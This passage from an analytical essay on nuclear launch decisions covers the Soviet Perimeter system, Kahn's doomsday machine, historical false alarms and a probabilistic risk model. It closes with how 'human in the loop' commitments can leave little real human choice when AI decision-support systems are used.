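*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter on Russian nuclear command, describes a rejected plan in which the leader could activate Perimeter at the first signs of an attack. The command rockets would then launch automatically unless the command post received an order to stop within a certain time. The leader could cancel after a false warning, but if the leader was dead, the launch would go ahead. Planners took into account that they might be unable to stop the countdown, and the chapter concludes that by all indications they never deployed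 this version. In the system they did adopt, a person at a central or reserve command centre orders the launch. That person can act without the leader only if the leader has given permission beforehand, the equipment confirms that communications are lost, and detectors record nuclear explosions on national territory.

The evidence favours the view that Perimeter kept a human in the bunker. Surikov had little reason to invent the rejection of his own design, and Danilevich worked close to the officer said to have rejected it. Korobushin and Kataev are not fully independent witnesses, because Korobushin gave his interview in Kataev's office and Kataev joined in. Hines and colleagues tried to avoid joint interviews because they feared one witness's memory would contaminate another's. As evidence for automated retaliation, the chapter is less independent than it seems, because its description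 of the command system draws mainly on a later book by Blair, with some material from Yarynich. In 2014, Blair still described Perimeter as having automated retaliation.

Some of the disagreement may be about words. Hoffman describes three officers who work through a checklist and then launch as making a decision, while Blair could describe them as carrying out a mechanical procedure. The officers' presence matters less than whether they were free to stop.

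### Kahn's doomsday machine

Once an attack has destroyed a country, destroying the attacker saves nobody, so an enemy might hope that the survivors would not retaliate. One remedy is to arrange the retaliation in advance so that nobody has a choice about it. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, examined the most extreme case in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, excerpted in *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (Kahn, 2014).

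Kahn imagined that for $10 billion the United States could build a device able to destroy all human life. It would sit deep underground, connected to a computer with hundreds of sensors around the country. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, the device would go off. Kahn thought that, apart from problems such as coding errors, this would seem the ideal deterrent to a direct attack, since a Soviet leader who ordered one would be killing the whole Soviet population.

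The idea of a doomsday machine becomes stranger if it is also used to punish lesser offences. Kahn imagined the United States publishing a list of acts forbidden to the Soviet Union and programming a computer to blow up the world if the Soviets committed any of them. The Soviets would hurry to build their own machine and publish their own list. The two lists would almost certainly be incompatible, because each would probably begin by forbidding the other side to build a doomsday machine.

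Kahn argued against such machines. He accepted that one would make deterrence as likely as possible to work, but held that if deterrence failed, the machine "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". If a machine makes a failure of deterrence ten times as deadly, it reduces expected deaths only if it cuts the chance of a catastrophe by more than nine tenths, counting the chance that it goes off by mistake. Kahn did not think human control would make such machines acceptable, since no country would want to pay billions to give a few people that power over the world. He believed that most leaders would rather accept a large risk of surprise attack than build one.

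Perimeter is closer to another of Kahn's inventions, the Homicide Pact Machine, which would guarantee that each side destroyed the other but spare the rest of the world. Kahn thought this machine had many of the same drawbacks in a milder form, and he worried that some people no longer found it bizarre. Perimeter commits its owner to retaliation less firmly than either of Kahn's machines, because Soviet leaders could leave it off, and a surprise attack might arrive before anyone had turned it on.

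### Deterrence, patience and secrecy

The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret even from its own arms negotiators. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) reports that Yuli Kvitsinsky, who led the Soviet side in arms talks when the system was new, said nobody had ever told him about it. George Shultz, the American secretary of state at the time, did not know of it either. Yarynich later called the secrecy "utter stupidity", because the system could deter only an adversary who knew about it.

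The journalist Nicholas Thompson, who interviewed some of the people behind Perimeter, said on American public radio that Soviet officials kept it secret out of habit and because they feared the Americans would find a way to disable or trick it (transcript published by KPBS, 2009). He also argued that its main purpose was to restrain the Soviet Union itself. A leader with only minutes to judge a doubtful warning does not need to fire at once if Perimeter will retaliate whatever happens. In Thompson's article, as quoted by WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, one Soviet source said the aim was "to cool down all these hotheads."

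Suppose a Soviet leader thinks a warning is 60 per cent likely to be real. Firing at once carries a 40 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war over a false alarm. Waiting avoids that risk, but without Perimeter it carries up to a 60 per cent chance of losing the power to retaliate. If Perimeter is sure to work, the country can still retaliate after waiting, so the leader has no reason to hurry. This reasoning requires the leader, and any adviser or general who might press for an early launch, to know about the system, but it does not require Americans to know.

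Secrecy is a serious objection to Perimeter as a deterrent, but the system could still make leaders more willing to wait before launching. Secrecy even helps with this if it makes the system harder to sabotage. However, Soviet leaders would not necessarily have waited. Surikov told Hines and colleagues that well-informed Soviet leaders doubted that the whole chain of systems, including communications, could ride out an attack and respond effectively, if at all. A leader with those doubts would still feel pressure to fire early. Korobushin said that the main objective in designing the control systems had been to launch as soon as sensors detected an attack, and boasted that an order could get from Moscow to every launch site in 13 seconds.

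Soviet planners therefore built both a way to wait and a way to fire quickly, and it is unclear from the interviews which a leader would have used. Thompson thought Perimeter made the world safer overall. Whether it did depends on how much it calmed Soviet leaders and how likely it was to go wrong, and nobody has good figures for either.

### Whether automated threats work better

Perimeter was a secret means of retaliation. A government could instead announce that a computer will launch its weapons, and use that threat to coerce other states. In *Delegating Destruction*, the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether such threats would be more persuasive than ordinary ones. They start from Schelling's point that a threat is hard to believe when carrying it out would be ruinous. A computer would carry it out anyway, unless someone had programmed it otherwise. They therefore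 reason that a leader who hands the launch decision to a computer should be more believable than one who keeps it or passes it to an officer, who could still refuse.

No government has openly made a threat of this kind, so Schwartz and Horowitz used survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read that it was 2030 and Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against the Russian troops there. In one version Putin would decide whether to launch, while in the other artificial intelligence would launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had given the order. Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear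 weapon if NATO attacked, and said whether Britain should join an attack anyway.

| Sample | Effect of automation on the estimated chance of nuclear use | Effect of automation on willingness to defy the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Up 12.3 percentage points | Strong opposition to defying it rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Up | Down, but not by a statistically significant amount |
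| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | None: about 39 per cent in both versions | Support for defying it fell by about 9 points |

The wording in the first experiment stated outright that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this statement from the later experiments to make the test harder. Members of the public each read one version, but because there were so few members of parliament, they read both, in random order.

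In the first experiment, automation raised the public's fear of an accidental launch by over 13 points, but it did not raise that fear among the members of parliament. Such fear could deter a government from building an automated system. It could also help the threat succeed, since people who fear an accident have another reason to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected a drawback, that automation would make the target country favour higher military spending and be less willing to disarm. They found no significant effect on either, perhaps because a nuclear threat alarms people so much even without automation.

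The parliamentary results don't fit the theory well. Automation was supposed to work by making the threat more believable, but it made the politicians more willing to back down without making them find the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less certain of their estimates when a computer was involved, or that they thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but neither was part of the original prediction.

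A bigger difficulty is that the scenario told respondents the automated system was real. In an actual crisis, the threatening government would have good reason to bluff, and could hardly prove its claim by showing its enemy the software. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) raise this objection themselves in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*. They reply that a reasonable suspicion might be enough, and that a leader who publicly announces such a system stakes their reputation on it. The experiments did not vary how sure respondents were that the system was real, so they cannot show how much suspicion would be needed.

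The effects were also modest. Between 42 and 47 per cent of the first sample supported defying Putin, whichever version they read. Answering a survey about Estonia is also very different from making the decision in a cabinet. Still, the results give a reason to worry that some government will be tempted to automate launch. Schwartz and Horowitz think no country should do so and propose a treaty against it, though they concede that compliance might be impossible to verify.

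### The leader, the duty officers and the sensors

The five questions give different answers for the leader who activates Perimeter and the officers who wait in the bunker.

Perimeter is activated at a clear moment, but the sources differ on who decides to do it: Blair names the general staff, the chapter on Russian command names the supreme commander, and Thompson says someone in the defence ministry. Any of them would have the authority and would understand the system's purpose, but would not know whether an attack was coming or what might later cut the communication lines. They might have days to think if a crisis built up slowly, but only minutes if they waited for a warning of missiles. Refusing to activate Perimeter would prevent a launch through it, though leaders could still order one in the ordinary way.

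So activating the system, like Eisenhower's approval of advance authority for his commanders, is a decision made before any launch, but it comes much closer to the launch. It is also easier to reverse. In Thompson's account, the process stops if the system can reach the defence ministry, so the leader can reverse the decision only while communications last.

In Hoffman's account, the duty officers have the authority to launch once every item on the checklist is a yes. They know that someone activated the system, that the lines are silent and that instruments have recorded explosions, but not who attacked, how heavily, or whether some of their leaders are alive in another bunker. No published account mentions a time limit for their decision. If they refused, the command rockets would stay in their silos unless a reserve command centre ordered a launch through another channel.

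The effect of a refusal would depend on whether the attack was real, which the officers could not see. Refusing would prevent the entire war if the signs were misleading, but if the attack was real it would save only people in the United States and nobody already under the bombs in the Soviet Union. If the officers were free to refuse, they would therefore be at a decision point, though a poor one. If their training taught them to treat a complete checklist as an order, they would be more like the American crews who match codes and turn keys. In either case, the Soviet leadership, which would not trust its generals with advance authority, would have left the last step to a few officers on shift.

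Yarynich saw this as a merit. "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military," he told Thompson, who quotes him in *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*.

Without the officers, nobody would have a choice once the leader had switched the system on. Whether it launched would depend on physical events and on sensor thresholds that engineers had set years before. The rejected countdown would have left the leader a choice, but doing nothing would have launched all the missiles. Even a leader who was alive, knew that the alarm was false and wanted to stop the countdown would have needed a working line to the command post.

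RAND counts a false indication of attack from Dead Hand among three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear war. When the interviewer asked Korobushin whether an earthquake could set the system off, he answered that it was not switched on, which is reassuring only outside a crisis. The combination of sensors he described also gives some protection, since an earthquake produces no flash or radiation. But an accidental explosion of a Soviet warhead near Moscow, like the one Stern imagined at Omaha, could set off every sensor and cut the communication lines, though an officer in the bunker might question whether the warhead was an enemy's.

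## False alarms and the minutes left to judge them

Perimeter's sensors detect explosions, so they cannot register an attack until warheads have landed. The satellites and radars that detect missiles in flight run all the time, and the officers who monitor them have only minutes to judge whether an attack is real. Four well-known false alarms occurred between 1979 and 1995, the first two in the United States, the third in the Soviet Union and the last in Russia.

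### Test data on the screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon's command centre showed a huge Soviet missile attack. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that this warning, unlike earlier false ones, had all the features of a strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. The data looked realistic because they came from a simulated attack, which got onto the live displays while NORAD was testing software on the computers it also used for warning.

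Press reports based on Pentagon briefings said a staff member had caused the false alarm by mistakenly loading a training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. Nobody had loaded the wrong tape, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the failure. Four months afterwards, he still did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

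NORAD launched ten fighters. The president's airborne command post, a converted Boeing 747, took off without the president. The alert went no further because NORAD's officers thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false, as they later told Senator Gary Hart.

Accounts differ on how long NORAD took to be sure there was no attack. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the test data ran for three minutes, and NORAD was confident after eight. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission*, which briefed NATO allies, gives less than six minutes, but its purpose was to reassure them. According to a later National Security Archive headline, 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens and NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. That conclusion contradicts the other two accounts and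 what the officers told Hart, so it is probably a mistake in the headline.

President Jimmy Carter found out afterwards. He wrote on Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation that the error "should have been reported to me immediately", according to the State Department's *National Security Policy*, a volume of official documents.

### The telephone call to Brzezinski

The best-known story about that day concerns Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, published it in 1996 as Brzezinski had told it to him. At three in the morning, Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, called to say that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called again to say the number was 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom called a third time and said that other warning systems showed no launches. Brzezinski had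 not woken his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) repeats the call as fact.

Documents released later make the story doubtful, at least for that date. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes a real warning call to Odom early on 3 October 1979, five weeks before. One of three radars on the West Coast had indicated a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom told Brzezinski about the call that day in a memorandum, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). He noted that the duty officer should technically have set up a different kind of call, which would have included Brzezinski and Brown. The officers had considered doing so.

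The missile counts also fit the false alarm of June 1980 better. A faulty chip put the digit 2 where there should have been zeros, and screens showed numbers such as 200 and 2,000. Gates's figure of 2,200 looks more like a result of that fault than like the 1,400 missiles reported for November. The June alarm also came in the early morning, and Odom listened in on the conference call.

The story is weak evidence that the United States came within a minute of a presidential decision in November 1979. David Aaron, Brzezinski's deputy, wrote to him that month that it was "not possible to figure out what happened", which would be strange if Brzezinski had been on the telephone throughout. None of this proves that Brzezinski invented the call. He may have combined several alarms into one, or Gates may have misremembered what he heard.

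### A 46-cent chip, June 1980

NORAD's computers regularly sent Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon messages giving the number of missiles detected, which was normally 000. On 3 June 1980 a 46-cent chip failed and changed some of the zeros to 2s, so the messages showed 2 submarine-launched missiles and then 200.

Strategic Air Command sent its bomber crews to their aircraft and had them start the engines. The president's airborne command post taxied into position. In the Pacific, another airborne command post took off after officers had found the warning to be false, and it stayed in the air for several hours.

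This alarm was easier to recognise as false than the one in November. A NORAD chronology, *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), records that different command centres saw different numbers at different times, that NORAD's own displays showed nothing, and that no sensor had detected a missile. Engineers then ran the computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false alarm recurred on 6 June. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) reports that some bomber crews again started their engines, but the president's aircraft stayed where it was. Budura records that the officers' conference call that day ended after two minutes.

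Brown later told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect chip fail again. Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

### Petrov and the missing visual channel

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in the bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet warning satellites. The computer indicated one American missile launch, then four more. Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and he told them it was false. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that the satellite system was new, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Barrett, in *False Alarms, True Dangers*, attributes the false alarm to reflected sunlight.

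According to Ryabikhin, who served in the Soviet air force, the designers of those satellites first planned two channels, one automatic and one in which an operator like Petrov would assess the situation by eye. They later removed the visual channel. The chief designers argued that highly qualified professionals had written the decision algorithm and kept testing and improving it, whereas an operator had much less training and his performance depended on his emotional state.

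Ryabikhin describes an arrangement in which the threat level rises automatically. The operator can use a separate line to report that the automatic warning has gone out and argue that it is a mistake. Ryabikhin does not say when the visual channel was removed, so it is unclear whether the removal affected Petrov.

The designers were probably right that the algorithm would do better than an operator on most days, but an operator looking at separate evidence is valuable on the rare days when the algorithm fails. To use invented figures, if the algorithm raised one serious false alarm every five years and the operator recognised nine out of ten of them, a false alarm would get past both only once in fifty years. The operator could make more mistakes than the algorithm overall and still be useful, as long as he made different ones. However, he might also dismiss a real attack. Ryabikhin concedes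 that nobody can foresee every natural event and write it into an algorithm, and sunlight at an unlucky angle is an example.

### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995 Norway launched a scientific rocket that looked on Russian radar like a Trident missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

Petrov's reasoning about numbers would not have helped here, because Barrett reports that Russian officials apparently feared that even a single warhead, exploding high above the country, could disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin. Russia has three nuclear briefcases, which Ryabikhin says belong to the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff. Permission to use nuclear weapons requires codes from at least two. Russia did not launch, and trackers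 soon saw that the rocket was heading away from Russian territory.

Barrett and colleagues knew of no other case in which a warning system led an American or Russian leader to consider immediate nuclear retaliation.

### How much time a leader has

In the American procedure that Barrett and colleagues describe, an alarm passes through three stages:

1. **Missile Display Conference.** One sensor system gives a sign of a possible attack, and officers investigate.
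2. **Threat Assessment Conference.** A second sensor system appears to confirm it.
3. **Missile Attack Conference.** NORAD has high confidence in the warning, and officers brief the president and the secretary of defense, who must decide whether to launch before the attack arrives.

Launch on warning means firing after sensors report an attack and before any warhead has landed. A country can require both satellites and radar to report the attack, or it can accept one of them, which gains several minutes but lets through more false alarms. Barrett and colleagues assume that both countries take the cautious approach in calm periods and the faster one in a crisis. Using estimates from the 1980s, they calculate how many minutes a leader would have to decide:

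| Country warned and type of missile | Both satellites and radar required | Either one sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| United States, land-based missiles | 15 (8 to 22.5) | 20 (15 to 25.5) |
| United States, submarine missiles | About 0 (0 to 2.5) | 3 (0 to 5.5) |
| Russia, land-based missiles | 11 (2 to 20) | 16 (9 to 23) |
| Russia, submarine missiles | About 0 (0 to 1) | About 0 (0 to 1) |

The first figure in each cell is the best guess. A leader warned of missiles from a nearby submarine may have no time to decide.

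In a crisis, it also takes less evidence from sensors to make an alarm credible. Barrett and colleagues cite Blair's finding that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and that signs of attack from any two were enough for high confidence. When intelligence already pointed to war, a single faulty sensor could supply the second sign. In a nuclear crisis, NORAD was also prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure as evidence of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it.

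### Estimating the risk

Barrett and colleagues used a fault tree to estimate how often false alarms might lead to war. A fault tree is a diagram that starts from a disaster and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Such diagrams are common in studies of nuclear power plants. They modelled false alarms as Poisson processes, which means that alarms occur independently of one another at a constant average rate. If disasters happen at an average rate of *x* a year, the chance of at least one in *t* years is 1 − e^(−*xt*).

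To find *x*, they took the yearly rate of each type of false alarm and multiplied it by the chance that each safeguard would fail. They then added up the results:

*x* = Σ (rate of alarm type *i* × chance that safeguard 1 fails × chance that safeguard 2 fails × …)

For illustration, suppose there is one mid-level false alarm a year, one in thirty of these alarms reaches the president, and the president launches in response to one in three of those. The yearly rate of launches based on false alarms is then 1 × 1/30 × 1/3, or about 0.011.

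When a low-level alarm occurs in a crisis, one safeguard is having enough time to find the mistake. If an alarm takes *y* minutes to resolve on average, the chance that it is still unresolved after *w* minutes is e^(−*w*/*y*). The best guess for *y* is 3.5 minutes. An American president with 20.25 minutes would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of still facing an unresolved alarm at the end of that time, while one with 3.25 minutes would have about a 40 per cent chance.

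The alarm rates come from American records for 1977 to 1983. Each year had between 43 and 255 low-level alarms and either zero or two mid-level alarms. Barrett and colleagues assumed that Russia's rates were similar and had not changed since. They put the yearly chance of an American-Russian crisis at between 0 and 6 per cent, with 2 per cent most likely, and assumed each crisis would last 13 to 30 days.

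Nobody knows how likely a leader is to launch on a convincing false alarm, because no leader has done it. Barrett and colleagues started by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then adjusted for past cases. For calm periods they had one case, the Norwegian rocket, in which the leader held back, and this lowered the average probability of launch to one in three. They had no cases for crises, so that average stayed at one in two.

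They ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn from these ranges. The median estimate of the yearly probability was 0.9 per cent. The mean was 2 per cent because a minority of runs gave very high figures. The 90 per cent range ran from 0.02 to 7 per cent. When they assumed that leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis, the median fell to 0.3 per cent and the mean to 1 per cent. At the most likely rate of crises, the two countries would spend less than half a day a year in crisis on average, yet crises account for about half of the danger in the main version of the model.

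All these results come from a preprint dated June 2013, which carries a notice that the final article differs significantly. The final article's supplement, *Appendix and Supplement* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013), confirms the alarm counts and decision times but contains no estimates of the yearly risk, so the figures of 0.009 and 0.02 can be attributed only to the preprint.

### Why the estimate is not a forecast

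A yearly risk of 0.9 per cent accumulates in the same way as Schelling's weekly risk of 1 per cent. If it stayed constant for 40 years, the chance of avoiding an inadvertent nuclear war throughout would be 0.991 to the power of 40, or about 70 per cent. The chance of at least one such war would be about 30 per cent.

Repeating the calculation with the ends of the 90 per cent range gives results from less than 1 per cent to about 95 per cent. This range is so wide that we can learn very little from the 30 per cent figure about how likely war is.

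The risk would also change over time, depending on how often crises happen, where submarines patrol and how well the sensors work. Barrett reported that by November 2015 Russia had only one working early-warning satellite in a highly elliptical orbit and none in geostationary orbit, and that its coverage was at a historical low.

False alarms are not independent of one another, although the model requires them to be. The three alarms of May and June 1980 came from the same bad chip, and the last happened while engineers were trying to find the cause.

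The number of past alarms depends on what counts as an alarm. Brzezinski (1978) told Carter in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* that there had been seven false alarms since 1960, while the model uses dozens or hundreds a year. Odom's undated note *Daily Report Item* mentions the third threat assessment call of the year, although the model's data allow no more than two.

The model's risk estimate also partly reflects a lack of evidence. The fewer mid-level alarms there have been, the fewer times officers have shown that they can stop one, and the higher the estimated chance that the next will reach the president. Halving the number of false alarms therefore does not halve the estimated risk.

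History provides only a loose check on estimates of the risk of inadvertent nuclear war. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without such a war would be grounds for rejecting a yearly risk above 8 per cent, but many much lower figures would also fit the record. Their median is close to the engineer Martin Hellman's estimate that deterrence has about a 1 per cent chance of failing each year. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because his figure covers every route to nuclear war and they took their crisis rate from his work. They advise readers to pay more attention to ranges and trends than to particular values.

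### Moving submarines and lowering alert

The model is more useful for comparing policies, since some of its errors affect both sides of a comparison. Barrett and colleagues tested two policies. In the first, a country keeps its missile submarines far enough from the other country's coast that their missiles would take as long to arrive as land-based ones. In the second, proposed by the arms-control researcher Pavel Podvig, a country secretly takes its forces off high alert for part of the time, so an enemy could never tell when it was safe to attack.

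| Policy | Median yearly risk if leaders might believe an alarm at any time | Median yearly risk if they would believe one only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| One country moves its submarines | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Both move their submarines | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| One country lowers alert half the time | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Both lower alert half the time | 0.005 | 0.001 |

Moving submarines gives officers more time to find the mistake, which matters most in a crisis, when unresolved low-level alarms become dangerous. But the other country has to believe that the submarines have moved, and checking would be difficult because submarines depend on staying hidden. A government might also exploit the new trust and bring its submarines back for a surprise attack.

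Barrett and colleagues find that lowering alert half the time removes about half the risk that a false alarm leads to a launch. This follows almost directly from their assumption that a false alarm can never lead to a launch while forces are off alert. The main difficulty is keeping the alert level secret, because if one country learned to detect the other's level first, it would know when to strike. Barrett and colleagues recommend that governments keep testing whether anyone can detect it.

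Some American officials also wanted more time. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* (June 1980), Odom compared the existing war plan to the German and Russian plans of 1914, which nobody could reverse once they had begun. He wanted command systems that could survive a very large attack, so the president could respond when he chose and "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

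### Human safeguards

After the false alerts of May and June 1980, Brown told Carter that the situation was "very serious", according to the National Security Archive. He warned that another malfunction might cause another false alert, but he trusted the people who read the data to notice the mistake. Because of these "human safeguards", he wrote, there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken".

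He had good evidence. In both American incidents, officers compared the screens with the sensor data and stopped. They also learned from the first incident, since NORAD launched no fighters in June 1980. Afterward, the Pentagon set up a separate computer for testing and required NORAD's commander to determine that the country was under attack before forces went beyond basic precautions.

In his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, the political scientist Scott Sagan disputed Brown's confidence. Sagan treated the false alarms as "normal accidents", failures to be expected in a system with so many connected parts. He thought officials had persuaded themselves that the command system was foolproof, and that blaming a cheap chip or a careless technician distracted them from flaws in its design. With slightly worse luck, such as a Soviet missile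 test during the alarm or a tense moment in relations with Moscow, nervous officers might have launched the bombers or done something worse.

Before the false alarm of November 1979, NORAD officials had recognised the danger of testing on the warning computers and asked for a separate system, but the request failed for lack of funds. GAO (1981), the auditing office of Congress, blamed NORAD's computer problems on poor management and the attempt to adapt inadequate computers to its work. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, wrote in a State Department (1979) memorandum that such false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

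Sagan's claim that the organisation was reluctant to learn is too strong if he means it learned nothing. But he is right that Brown's evidence is limited. Officers stopped the alarms of 1979 and 1980 when there was no nuclear crisis, and they had sensor data that contradicted the screens. In a crisis they might have had less time, required less proof and strongly expected an attack. A good record in calm conditions cannot justify a claim of "no chance" in a crisis.

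Brown's safeguards also applied only to American forces. When reporters asked the Pentagon what would happen if Soviet officers saw those forces going on alert and put their own on alert in response, an unnamed official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as America's.

### Judging evidence and choosing war

Petrov and the officers at NORAD had the job of saying whether a warning was real, though they are often described as people who decided not to start a nuclear war. By the five questions, they had a moment to act, understood what was at stake, and had a few minutes, but they had no authority to launch anything. If they had got it wrong, there would still have been no war unless a leader gave the order.

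Petrov helped protect against nuclear war by concluding that there were no missiles, not by refusing to take part. If the false alarm had been more convincing, with hundreds of launches that radar seemed to confirm, an equally humane officer could have reported an attack, and his superiors would have thought he had done his duty.

A leader who receives the warning has the authority that the officers lack, and refusing to launch would prevent the war if the alarm is false. Yeltsin was in that position in 1995. The weak point is the third question, because the leader knows what nuclear war means but not whether one has already begun. A strong wish to avoid starting one may therefore not help.

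Schelling's remedy, forces that can survive an attack, lets a leader wait without knowing whether the alarm is real. Whether waiting is reasonable therefore depends on earlier decisions about where submarines patrol and what a command bunker can withstand. Other earlier decisions, such as refusing to fund a test computer or removing a visual channel, affect how good the evidence is. By the time an alarm reaches a president, the president can do little about it except believe or doubt the officers who say their confidence is high.

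## Human approval that settles nothing

When a president believes officers who report an attack and orders a launch, a person has still made the decision. Governments have responded to fears about AI and nuclear weapons mainly by promising to keep what officials call a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve before a system acts. This promise rules out a machine that launches on its own, but it does not guarantee that the person giving approval has much left to decide.

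### How a choice becomes a formality

The main concern is decision-support systems, programs that analyse information and recommend what to do. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that there is a gap in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on lethal autonomy. The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but not software that analyses intelligence, suggests targets or ranks courses of action for a commander.

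Such software first affects a decision by selecting what people see. An officer can reject a recommendation, but can hardly question a radar track the software discarded or an option it left off the list. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes AI taking over sensing, targeting and parts of judgment, which would ideally leave people more time for higher-level choices. People then base those choices on work they have not seen.

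The software can also produce more targets than people can check. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, imagines human analysts who find a hundred lawful targets a year and an AI system that finds fifty a day. At about 18,000 targets a year, the same staff would have less than one hundredth of the time for each. Armies may also reduce the staff. One American corps, using a targeting system called Maven, needed twenty people to match a unit that had required more than two thousand during the invasion of Iraq.

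Disagreeing with a machine usually takes more work than agreeing, because the person has to find contrary evidence and explain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions they believed came from AI. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and people who thought well of AI also corrected fewer. An officer who dismisses an alarm in a missile warning centre risks far more than extra effort, because the attack might be real.

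An operator may lack the information to dispute a machine's result, as well as the time. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) contrasts systems that follow written rules, which always give the same answer to the same input, with neural networks, which learn patterns from data. It is difficult to find out why a neural network reached a result.

These conditions encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. A small drop in how carefully people check can have a large effect. If a warning system raises 1,000 false alarms and a reviewer catches 99 per cent of them, ten get past. If the reviewer comes to trust the system and catches only 90 per cent, 100 get past.

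The number of false alarms that get past the reviewer is the total number multiplied by the share the reviewer misses. If an upgrade halved the false alarms but also made the reviewer catch only 90 per cent of them instead of 99, five times as many would get past. The upgrade would have to remove nine tenths of the false alarms to keep that number from rising. These figures are invented, but better machines do seem to make people less careful. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more errors of this kind with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

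### What governments have promised

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That wording does not define control or mention the warnings and analysis that lead up to the decision. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call the statement a valuable first step that leaves much work to do.

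The American commitment in law is section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2025, which AI Frontiers summarizes as calling for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. As summarized, the provision requires a person to take part but does not specify what they must know, how much time they must have, or whether they must be able to see the evidence behind a machine's assessment.

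The most detailed text is the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), also known as resolution 80/23, which the Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025. In it the Assembly does two main things:

- It demands that humans keep "control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI.
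- It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming this and stating that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

The Assembly also expressed concern that AI could distort the conditions in which leaders decide and leave them less time. But the resolution is not legally binding, and *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that governments have yet to settle how to define human control, what counts as oversight, and how to hold anyone accountable when the systems are secret.

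No nuclear-armed state voted for the text, which passed 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Russia argued that the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored the possible benefits of AI in these systems, and China gave a similar reason for abstaining. The votes show that the nuclear powers resist outside rules on the systems that surround the launch decision, but not that any of the nine plans to automate a launch.

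Britain and France, two of the states that voted against the resolution, make the widest promise. The resolution's preamble says they have a long-standing policy of keeping humans in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and analysis. But an analyst who only glances at a machine's assessment before passing it on still counts as involved.

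Software could combine satellite and radar data into a report of an attack, officers could approve the report in thirty seconds, and a president with four minutes left could order a launch. On a narrow reading, no one would have broken any of these promises.

### Experiments on trusting the machine

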